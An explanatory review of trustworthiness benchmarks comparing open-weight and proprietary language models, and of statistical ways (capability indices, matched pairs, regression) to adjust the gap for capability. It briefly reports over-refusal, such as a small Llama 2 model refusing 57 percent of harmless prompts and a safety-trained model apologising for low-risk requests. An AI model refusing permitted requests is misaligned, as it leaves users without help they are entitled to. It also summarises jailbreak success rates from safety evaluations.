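# Open-weight and proprietary language models: does the trustworthiness gap survive controlling for general capability?

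## What is compared when open-weight and proprietary models are scored for trustworthiness?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict which word or piece of a word comes next. It answers a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, by making that prediction repeatedly. People now use these models for legal drafts, medical notes and computer code, so besides testing competence, researchers check whether a model's answers are true, whether it will help someone do harm, whether it treats groups of people alike and whether it gives away private information. Together, these qualities are usually called trustworthiness.

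Trustworthiness tests have often ranked proprietary models above open-weight ones. This ranking has at least two possible explanations. Developers of proprietary models may take more care over trustworthiness, or the proprietary models tested may have been more capable, since more capable models do better on many kinds of tests.

### Open-weight and proprietary models

A model's weights are numbers, learned in training, that set the strengths of the connections inside its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run, study or alter the model. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi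 K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

A proprietary model's developer keeps its weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or licensed hosts. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. Users send text to the provider's machines and get text back.

Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish a model's weights withhold its training code and training data, so open-weight models are usually not open source.

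The label also describes only how a model is distributed. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own applications and programming interface, and published the weights later. Until then, the model was proprietary by the definition above. Publishing the weights did not change the answers it would give on a test. If the two groups differ on average, then, the cause has to be something that tends to accompany the decision to publish: how capable the model is, how its developer trained it, or what the developer adds around it.

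That last possibility affects what a tester is measuring. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and puts out text, using one or more language models. The procedure may also include deployment safeguards, which are the filters, standing instructions and monitors that a provider places around a model. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro and runs it alone is testing only the model, while someone who types the same prompts into a company's chat page is testing the whole product, including any safeguards.

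### What a trustworthiness benchmark does

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of marking them. The tester sends each prompt to the model, collects the responses, and marks some of them by checking whether they match the correct option. Open-ended responses need a judge, either a person or, more cheaply, another language model with marking instructions. The marks on related items add up to a score for one trustworthiness dimension, a quality the benchmark scores separately. If a model declines 430 of 500 harmful requests, it scores 86 percent on that part of the safety dimension. Many benchmarks then average the dimensions into one overall figure and rank the models by it.

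Researchers mostly agree on which dimensions of trustworthiness to compare. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, names eight principles, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. The last two concern developers and institutions as much as models, and are hard to test with prompts. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tests language models on the other six. Some researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The items below are invented but typical of those used in testing.

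| Dimension | Example item | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "What happens to chewing gum if you swallow it?" | Saying that it passes through the body, and not repeating the myth that it stays for years |
| Safety | "Write a message that will trick my grandmother into sending me her bank password." | Declining |
| Fairness | "An engineer and a nurse walked in. Which one is the woman?" | Saying that the sentence gives no way to tell |
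| Robustness | The same sum twice, the second time with typing errors and an irrelevant sentence | The right answer both times |
| Privacy | An email thread, then a stranger's request for one correspondent's home address | Withholding the address |
| Machine ethics | "I read my flatmate's diary while she was out. Was that wrong?" | A judgment that most people would accept |
| Calibration | "Which is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper? How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" | Over many questions, being right about 80 percent of the time when the stated confidence is 80 |

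The definitions behind these items are looser than the scores suggest. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes TrustLLM's reasonably clear definition of truthfulness, "accurate representation of information, facts, and results". But TrustLLM's machine ethics category covers agreement with general moral standards, behaviour in particular ethical situations, and what it calls emotional awareness, which may not belong in one number. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that neither high accuracy nor equal numbers across groups is enough to establish fairness. Robustness is the least consistently defined. Bengio and colleagues use it for safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks, while many test items check only whether an answer survives a change of wording.

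The items also differ in how much knowledge they require. A weak model can fail the chewing gum question because it doesn't know the answer. Declining to write the message to the grandmother takes little knowledge, and a stronger model that goes along with the request will write a more convincing message. An overall average combines both kinds of item in proportions that the benchmark's designers chose. Two models can both average 75 when one scores 95 on safety and 55 on truthfulness and the other scores the reverse.

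### General capability, parameter count and training compute

General capability is the underlying strength reflected in a model's scores on knowledge, reasoning and similar tasks. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming and science questions too, so it makes sense to estimate this strength with one number, a capability score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Bengio and colleagues use, combines the results of 39 benchmarks into such a score.

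Parameter count measures a model's size. Many recent models have two counts, total and active, because a mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters on a given piece of text. TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and about 104 billion active. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from a Paris company, has 1 trillion in total and 52 billion active.

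Training compute is the number of calculations that went into producing the weights. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six calculations for each active parameter and each piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of text

A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion pieces of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Under the rule, compute rises with model size. Capability tends to rise with both, because a larger model can store more information and a longer training run provides more of it.

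A model's size is only loosely tied to its scores, though. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the older Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from bulk text. This adjusts the parameters a model already has, so the model stayed the same size while its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Three extra weeks of training raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent, also without making the model larger. Mistral's published chart of those results shows Kimi K3 at 21 percent, although Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large as Mistral Large 4.

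Size is an even weaker guide to capability when models come from different years. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a steady rise in capability per parameter as data, algorithms and designs improve. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), this trend is usually stated as a doubling about every three and a half months, which lets a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 match one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests. Li accepts this for reasoning and following instructions but finds that it fails for facts. Across 100 open-weight models with known dates, recall of obscure facts at a given size showed no significant change over time. A small new model can therefore reason as well as a large old one but recall fewer facts. This difference matters for any truthfulness test that relies on recall, and matching models by size can produce different pairs than matching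 them by capability.

Capability also depends on how a model is run. Bengio and colleagues describe how recent models improve their answers by generating long intermediate reasoning, which uses more compute at inference. Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high settings for this reasoning. One set of weights can have several capability scores, so a careful comparison has to use the same setting for the capability and trustworthiness tests.

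Two of the three quantities are mostly unavailable for proprietary models. Nikolić (2026) notes in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* that developers of the most widely used models often withhold parameter counts. Information about training compute is scarce for both proprietary and open-weight models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that training compute is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 points out of 100 for overall transparency.

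Outsiders can estimate a proprietary model's size only roughly. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, and used 93 open-weight models to measure how the share of correct answers rises with parameter count. The relation then gives an estimate of a proprietary model's size from its score, with a margin of about a factor of three in either direction. But models with heavy safety training decline some questions they could answer. Li reports that this can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge, which makes these models look smaller than they are. Adjusting for size with these estimates would therefore introduce an error tied to one of the qualities being compared.

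### Confounding, the raw gap and the adjusted gap

Suppose two schools give the same reading test and the first school's average is ten points higher, but the first school tested mostly eleven-year-olds and the second mostly nine-year-olds. Older children read better wherever they go to school, so the ten-point gap is poor evidence about the teaching. Age is a confounder here because it differs between the groups and also affects the score. Confounding is the mixing of a confounder's effect, here that of age, with the effect we want to measure, here that of teaching.

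Differences in capability can confound comparisons of trustworthiness between open-weight and proprietary models. Bengio and colleagues report that proprietary models are more capable on average, and that in late 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best proprietary ones by about a year on the Epoch index. The groups overlap, however. Moonshot AI reports that its open-weight K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra, both proprietary. The capability gap in a trustworthiness benchmark therefore depends on which models it includes. If it compares the average score of many small open-weight models with that of a few large proprietary ones, it is also comparing less capable models with more capable ones.

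The raw gap is the average score of the proprietary models minus the average score of the open-weight models. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains after holding capability, size or release date constant. In a made-up example, every strong model scores 80 on some dimension and every weak model scores 60, whether proprietary or open-weight. A benchmark tests three strong proprietary models and one weak one, which average 75, and one strong open-weight model and three weak ones, which average 65. The raw gap is 10 points, but the gap adjusted for capability is zero because equally capable models score the same. If each proprietary model scored 4 points higher, perhaps because of better safety training, the raw gap would be 14 points and the adjusted gap would be 4.

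Confounding can also hide a gap. Suppose strong models do worse on some dimension. Strong open-weight models score 60 and weak ones score 80, while proprietary models score 10 points higher at each level. If a quarter of the open-weight models and three quarters of the proprietary models are strong, both groups average 75. The raw gap is then zero, even though the gap adjusted for capability is 10 points.

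Whether the raw or the adjusted gap is more useful depends on the question. A hospital choosing between two products needs their raw scores and has no reason to correct for one model being more capable. The adjusted gap helps show whether proprietary developers do anything for trustworthiness beyond building more capable models.

### Rank correlation

Capability can confound a comparison only on dimensions where it correlates with the trustworthiness score, so researchers need to measure that correlation. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. It ranges from 1 when the rankings are identical to −1 when they are exactly reversed, with 0 meaning no tendency either way.

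Take five invented models, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest):

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | Refusal of harmful requests (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (1) | 41 (1) | 62 (2) |
| B | 45 (2) | 58 (3) | 90 (5) |
| C | 52 (3) | 55 (2) | 55 (1) |
| D | 70 (4) | 73 (4) | 71 (4) |
| E | 88 (5) | 79 (5) | 66 (3) |

Capability and truthfulness give nearly the same order; only B and C trade places. To get the correlation, take each model's difference in rank, square it and add up the squares. With no tied scores, the formula for *n* models is

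ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For truthfulness, the squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For refusals, they add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. These are capability correlations, meaning rank correlations across models between a trustworthiness score and the capability score. In this example, there would be strong reason to suspect that capability confounds a raw gap in truthfulness between a stronger and a weaker group. Capability would have much less to do with a raw gap in refusals.

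Ranks are practical because benchmarks use different scales and many have scores that bunch up near the top. But ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores, so Model E could score 99 on truthfulness instead of 79 and the correlation would stay at 0.9. With only five models, a high correlation can also arise by chance. If truthfulness were unrelated to capability, all 120 possible orders of the models would be equally likely. Of these, 27, or nearly one in four, would give a correlation of 0.5 or more, and 5 would give 0.9 or more.

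## What gaps did the benchmarks report, and how unequal were the models?

The view that proprietary models are more trustworthy goes back to benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. The strongest model in those tests was OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4, and most of the open-weight models were small. Later benchmarks included larger open-weight models, and the results were more mixed.

### The first text benchmarks

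*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scored models from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, fairness, machine ethics and three forms of robustness (to deliberately altered text, to unfamiliar styles and topics, and to misleading examples in the prompt). It focused on two proprietary models, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and covered open-weight models in an appendix, including Alpaca, RedPajama, and Meta's Llama and Llama 2. Llama 2 led on four of the eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness. So even in 2023, whether proprietary models looked better depended a good deal on which perspectives the average included.

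The comparison between the two OpenAI models shows that greater capability can either help or hurt trustworthiness. GPT-4, the more capable model, usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. The probability of toxic output stayed below 32 percent for both models with ordinary prompts, but rose to almost 100 percent with the researchers' jailbreaks.

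The best-known statement of the gap is *TrustLLM*, first posted in January 2024 (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). *TrustLLM* tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Four models were proprietary and of undisclosed size: GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2. The other 12 were open-weight, listed here with their sizes in billions of parameters: ChatGLM2 (6), Mistral (7), Oasst (12), Baichuan, Koala and WizardLM (13 each), Vicuna (7, 13 and 33) and Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70).

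Ten of the 12 open-weight models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Sun and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 had around 1 trillion parameters. If that is right, GPT-4 was about 14 times as large as the largest open-weight model tested and nearly 80 times as large as a typical one.

Sun and colleagues reported that proprietary models generally did much better than most open-weight ones. They also reported that trustworthiness rises with utility, their term for effectiveness at reasoning, summarising and similar work, which is close to general capability. Their trustworthiness rankings often resembled those on general leaderboards such as MT-Bench. The gap could therefore just be a difference in utility, but they compared the two groups without adjusting for model size or utility.

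The published scores give a sense of how much size could matter. One truthfulness test used four sets of questions to measure how well models answer from their own knowledge. Averaged over the four sets, the proprietary models got 31 percent right and the open-weight models 20 percent, a raw gap of 11 points. But scores also rose steeply with size inside each open-weight family. Llama 2 scored 20 percent with 7 billion parameters, 24 with 13 billion and 31, the same as the proprietary average, with 70 billion. The three Vicuna models scored 13, 18 and 26. Size doesn't explain everything, since Mistral came second only to GPT-4 with just 7 billion parameters. Still, the gap would probably have been much smaller if the test had included more open-weight models as large as the largest Llama 2.

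On safety, however, the three Llama 2 models took the first three places when prompts asked for help with something harmful, and came first, second and fourth against jailbreaks. Even the smallest Llama 2 ranked above GPT-4 on both tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety simply increases with capability. But that model also refused 57 percent of a set of harmless prompts.

The open-weight models also differed in how much human data went into them. Meta had used more than a million human annotations to refine the chat versions of Llama 2, while Oasst, a volunteer-style research project from LAION, had about 22,000 human demonstrations. We can learn little from their average about how publishing the weights affects a model. In the proprietary group, Sun and colleagues switched off PaLM 2's safety restrictions because these had left many of its answers blank.

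### Models that also read images

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 4 proprietary and 17 open-weight multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on 32 tasks. Across all the models, general capability and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.60. Zhang and colleagues also made a stronger claim than Sun and colleagues had, writing that the best open-weight models had caught up with or passed proprietary ones on several general benchmarks but still trailed well behind in trustworthiness.

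That argument is about equally capable models, so it comes closer to an adjusted comparison than anything in the earlier benchmarks. But it is informal, because Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate the size of the gap among models with similar capability scores. They attributed the proprietary lead to safety training and guardrails.

A year later Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, expanded the benchmark to 30 models, 7 proprietary and 23 open-weight, and named it MultiTrust-X. The correlation between capability and the overall trustworthiness score was now 0.69. This is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves where Spearman's uses ranks. Its square gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

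0.69² ≈ 0.48

Capability could therefore account for about half of the variation in overall trustworthiness among these models. Differences in training, as well as noise, could both contribute to the other half.

Zhang and colleagues report that scores for truthfulness, low toxicity and awareness of private information rise and fall together to some extent, perhaps because all three depend on recognising what is in a picture. Most other pairs of dimensions are only weakly related. The researchers call robustness and safety "relatively independent of general capabilities" and treat truthfulness as the better indicator of a model's general usefulness.

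The gap between the two groups also varied by dimension:

- **Safety:** The difference was very large. GPT-4V and Claude 3 declined to describe 69.5 percent of pornographic or violent images on average, while most open-weight models declined none.
- **Privacy:** Models averaged 72 percent at spotting private information in an image. Judging whether a question about the image asked for private information was harder. Most models did no better than guessing, but GPT-4V and Gemini Pro stayed above 70 percent.
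- **Truthfulness:** Proprietary models were better at resisting misleading images. On basic perception the order could reverse: in a test of locating objects, Gemini Pro got 8 percent right and the open-weight InternVL-Chat 42 percent.
- **Robustness:** Unusual image styles made little difference to either group. Against deliberately altered images, two open-weight models with large image encoders held up well, while the proprietary Qwen-VL-Plus gave the attacker's chosen answer more than half the time.
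- **Fairness:** Nearly all models turned down questions that invited a stereotype, with an average refusal rate of 94 percent. Larger differences appeared when the researchers asked for opinions.

On the overall leaderboard, the proprietary models average 69.9 out of 100 and the open-weight models 53.6, a raw gap of 16 points. Most of that gap comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose four models score between 72.8 and 78.3. The other three proprietary models, Qwen-VL-Plus, Hunyuan-V and Gemini 1.0 Pro, score between 59.6 and 63.5. The open-weight Phi-3.5-Vision, which Microsoft trained for safety before release, scores higher than all three, at 66.3.

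Zhang and colleagues also avoided the problem of comparing unequal models by modifying a single one. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, scored 48.5 overall. After further training on VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 safety examples that are mostly refusals, it scored 67.4. Its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 37 to 98, while its score for basic truthfulness fell from 54 to 48. When they added written reasoning to the examples and used a more robust image encoder, the overall score reached 69.7, almost exactly the proprietary average.

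A small amount of safety training moved the overall score by more than the raw gap between the groups, even though the model got no larger and lost some general ability. So capability could well correlate with trustworthiness at 0.69 while a large gap remains between equally capable models. Refusing can also raise an overall score considerably, and the VLGuard model often opened with "I'm sorry" even when the request carried little risk.

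### Larger open-weight models, and a return to small ones

By 2025 researchers could test open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15,680 questions about finance, compared four proprietary models with four large open-weight models and three smaller models specialised in finance. The proprietary models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The large open-weight models were Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 (235 billion parameters, 22 billion active).

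Two of the truthfulness tests gave quite different gaps. In one, the figures needed to answer each question had been removed, so the only right response was to decline. The proprietary models gave a confident false answer 25 percent of the time on average, and the four large open-weight models 24 percent. Scores varied widely within both groups, so this is effectively a tie. The other test required calculations based on long financial documents, and the proprietary models got 63 percent right, compared with 55 percent for the large open-weight models.

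The size of the raw gap depends on whether the three finance models are included. Hu and colleagues ran them on their own hardware, so they count as open-weight. Including them lowers the open-weight average on the calculation test from 55 to 50 percent and widens the gap from 8 points to 13. Two of the three have 7 billion parameters and scored 32 and 39 percent. The third has 70 billion and scored 58 percent, in line with the much larger general models. Hu and colleagues suggest that size probably explains the two low scores.

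Hu and colleagues report that o4-mini did best on safety. Of the four kinds of attack they tried, only one worked on most models: an automated search for wording that makes a model begin its reply with something like "Sure". It worked on GPT-4.1 and failed only on o4-mini. They suspect that o4-mini assigns probabilities to words in an unusual way that defeats this search. If so, its result is weak evidence of how carefully proprietary developers train their models.

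Open-weight models did better than proprietary ones on some aspects of fairness. DeepSeek-V3 was strong at treating industries alike when recommending shares. Fin-R1, one of the 7-billion-parameter models, did well on a test of whether a customer's age, gender or race changes a prediction about loan repayment. No model did well at disclosing conflicts of interest. GPT-4.1 mini graded both the calculations and the safety responses even though it was one of the models tested, which is a weakness of the design.

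*Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines models that answer using documents fetched by a search system. They first posted it in September 2024, but the current version covers much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the Qwen3.5 family. It compares 8 proprietary and 11 open-weight models and again finds the proprietary ones ahead.

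This set of models is about as unequal as the one in *TrustLLM*. The open-weight ones are Qwen and Ministral models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. At least five are base models, released without the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline requests. One test fetches emails and prompts the model for people's addresses without instructing it to protect them. The test gives a point for each refusal, though base models have not been specifically trained to refuse.

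Most of the tests are also short. The privacy, factuality, fairness and robustness tests have 50 questions each. With so few questions, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so modest differences between two models mean very little.

| Benchmark | Open-weight models | Proprietary models | Reported gap | Control for capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Llama, Llama 2, Alpaca, RedPajama and others | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Mixed; Llama 2 led on four of eight perspectives | None |
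| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 12 models, 6 to 70 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2 | Proprietary generally ahead; Llama 2 an exception | None; correlation with utility noted |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiTrust, 2024 | 17 models, including LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM | 4 models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 | Proprietary ahead | Informal; correlation of 0.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiTrust-X, 2025 | 23 models, mostly 7 to 13 billion where the name gives a size | 7 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Tencent | 16 points on the overall score | Informal; correlation of 0.69 |
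| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | 4 large general models, 3 finance models (7 to 70 billion) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary ahead on most tasks, behind on parts of fairness | None; large models on both sides |
| Zhou and colleagues, current version | 11 models, 3 to 27 billion | 8 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary ahead | Several sizes within each open-weight family |

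### How far apart are the two groups now?

The best open-weight models are closer to the best proprietary ones than these rosters suggest. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models trailed proprietary ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That estimate covers a single field, so it doesn't show that the lag has halved since late 2025, when it was about a year on the Epoch index.

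Equally capable pairs of models are easier to find when the open-weight and proprietary groups are closer in capability. Suppose the open-weight models in a benchmark have capability scores from 20 to 50, and the proprietary models from 45 to 90. The groups overlap only from 45 to 50, a range that may contain two or three models. To compare a proprietary model at 80 with an equally capable open-weight model, a researcher would have to extrapolate from much weaker open-weight models. *DecodingTrust* gives a reason to be wary of this, since it found GPT-4 easier to jailbreak than the weaker GPT-3.5. If the open-weight models also reached 80, the researcher could compare the two directly.

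A six-month lag also means that today's best open-weight models are about as capable as the best proprietary models of six months ago. Those older models are therefore a natural comparison, if their developers still offer them.

The overlap in a benchmark still depends on which models the researchers choose. Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 alongside open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, although Hu and colleagues had already tested an open-weight model nearly nine times that size in 2025.

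## How can a comparison be adjusted for capability or size?

To compare open-weight and proprietary models at equal capability, a researcher needs a capability score for each model and a way to hold that score constant. Mistakes in either can create a false trustworthiness gap between the groups or hide a real one.

### Building a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, popularised a way of turning a table of benchmark results into one number for each model. It has four steps:

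1. Arrange the results in a matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Every benchmark then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.
3. Find the first principal component. If each model is a point whose coordinates are its standardised scores, this is the direction along which the points differ most. It consists of one weight for each benchmark, and the squares of the weights add up to 1.
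4. Project each model onto that direction by multiplying its standardised scores by the weights and adding up the results.

For a model with standardised scores z₁ to zₖ on *k* benchmarks with weights w₁ to wₖ, the formula is

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

In an invented example, a knowledge benchmark has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a mathematics benchmark has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20.

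| Model | Knowledge (standardised) | Mathematics (standardised) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 46 (−1.4) | 12 (−1.4) | −2.0 |
| Q | 58 (−0.2) | 44 (0.2) | 0 |
| R | 62 (0.2) | 36 (−0.2) | 0 |
| S | 74 (1.4) | 68 (1.4) | 2.0 |

When there are only two benchmarks and their scores rise together, both weights are always about 0.71. Model S therefore gets 0.71 × 1.4 + 0.71 × 1.4 ≈ 2.0. Models Q and R tie, although Q scores higher on mathematics and R scores higher on knowledge. The scores also depend on which models are in the table, since a score of 0 is the average of this group.

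The method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, or a way to estimate the missing ones, and published results have many gaps. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. To work around the gaps, they estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners can compare students who sat different exams.

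The Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same approach. It now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links the estimates to the results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores change around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, and a model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

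The index has a fixed scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so researchers can use it across studies. Each score comes with a range that has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value. But a model needs at least four informative results to get a score. In October 2025, Epoch AI still had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b, then one of the leading open-weight models.

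### What a single score leaves out

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, so a single number can represent capability fairly well. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, the first principal component accounted for 71 percent of the variation among chat models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that general capability accounted for only about half of the variation in scores in the newer data behind the Epoch index. The next largest pattern, which was of borderline statistical significance, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were unusually good at tasks that involve operating a computer over many steps, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, while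 several Claude models scored lower than predicted on one that uses images.

Two models with the same index score can therefore have different strengths. If a trustworthiness test depends on one of those strengths, some of the difference in capability will remain after the adjustment.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) raises the more basic objection that the dominant component in results from a public leaderboard appears to be largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns proposes a model in which size helps predict capability, and capability then predicts benchmark scores with some error. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that uses principal components. If Kearns is right, adjusting for a score on the dominant component partly means adjusting for size.

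### Matched pairs

Suppose a benchmark scores three open-weight models and three proprietary models on two trustworthiness dimensions. On dimension 1, every model scores 20 + 0.8 × capability. On dimension 2, open-weight models score 50 and proprietary models score 66, whatever their capability.

| Model | Capability | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight 1 | 30 | 44 | 50 |
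| Open-weight 2 | 40 | 52 | 50 |
| Open-weight 3 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Proprietary 1 | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| Proprietary 2 | 60 | 68 | 66 |
| Proprietary 3 | 70 | 76 | 66 |

The raw gap is 16 points on both dimensions. The simplest adjustment is to compare only models with the same capability. The two models with a capability of 50 differ by 0 points on dimension 1 and 16 on dimension 2, so capability explains all of the raw gap on dimension 1 and none of it on dimension 2.

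Matching requires few assumptions, but here it uses only two of the six models because the groups overlap at just one capability level. It therefore can't estimate the gap at 30 or 70. Real comparisons have the same problem near the top of the capability range. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have scored 8 points below the best proprietary ones on average since January 2026, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest proprietary models therefore usually have no equally capable open-weight match. Pairing the best models released around the same date also wouldn't match them on capability.

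Further down the scale, some open-weight and proprietary models match closely. In October 2025, an updated version of the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and the proprietary Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had an index score of 136.2. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 139.1 with up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning, so the match depends on the reasoning setting.

The estimated lag also depends on how close two scores must be to count as level. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lag of a year on the same index. One reason may be that Epoch AI treats models as level when the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126.

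Comparing a single pair of models can be misleading. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with jailbreaks tailored to ten countries, such as requests for help with a rental-deposit fraud common in South Korea. It also measured general ability with Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many languages. In Korean, the open-weight A.X-K1 answered 82.4 percent of these questions correctly and the proprietary GPT-5.4 answered 84.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. But the jailbreaks succeeded 90 percent of the time against A.X-K1 and 45 percent of the time against GPT-5.4.

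The adjusted gap in favour of the proprietary model looks large here, but it reverses when GPT-5.4 is paired with SOLAR-100B, another open-weight Korean model. SOLAR-100B got 82.0 percent of the questions right, and the jailbreaks succeeded against it 32 percent of the time. That rate is low partly because SOLAR-100B gave irrelevant or incoherent replies to a third of the jailbreaks, and these count as failed attacks. A useful matched comparison therefore needs many pairs and a look at what the models wrote.

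### Regression

Regression uses all six models by fitting this equation to their scores:

score = a + b × capability + g × proprietary

The last variable is 1 for a proprietary model and 0 for an open-weight one. Fitting finds the values of a, b and g that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The value of b is the number of points the score rises per point of capability, and g is the adjusted gap. The best fit is a = 20, b = 0.8 and g = 0 on dimension 1, and a = 50, b = 0 and g = 16 on dimension 2.

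The adjusted gap is also the raw gap minus the part that capability predicts:

g = raw gap − b × difference in average capability

The proprietary models average 60 on capability and the open-weight models average 40, so the adjusted gap on dimension 1 is 16 − 0.8 × 20 = 0.

Regression uses every model, but it assumes that the score rises with capability along a straight line, with the same slope in both groups. Suppose instead that every model scores 44 up to a capability of 40, 52 at 50, and 60 from 60 upwards. Open-weight and proprietary models still score the same at the same capability, but the raw gap is 10.7 points and the fitted slope is 0.4. Regression then gives an adjusted gap of 10.7 − 0.4 × 20 = 2.7 points, which comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a curve.

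Such curves are common because scores level off near the bottom and top of a test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that its index isn't linearly related to benchmark accuracy. Plotting the scores will often reveal a curve, but when the groups overlap little, it can be hard to tell a curve from a gap between them.

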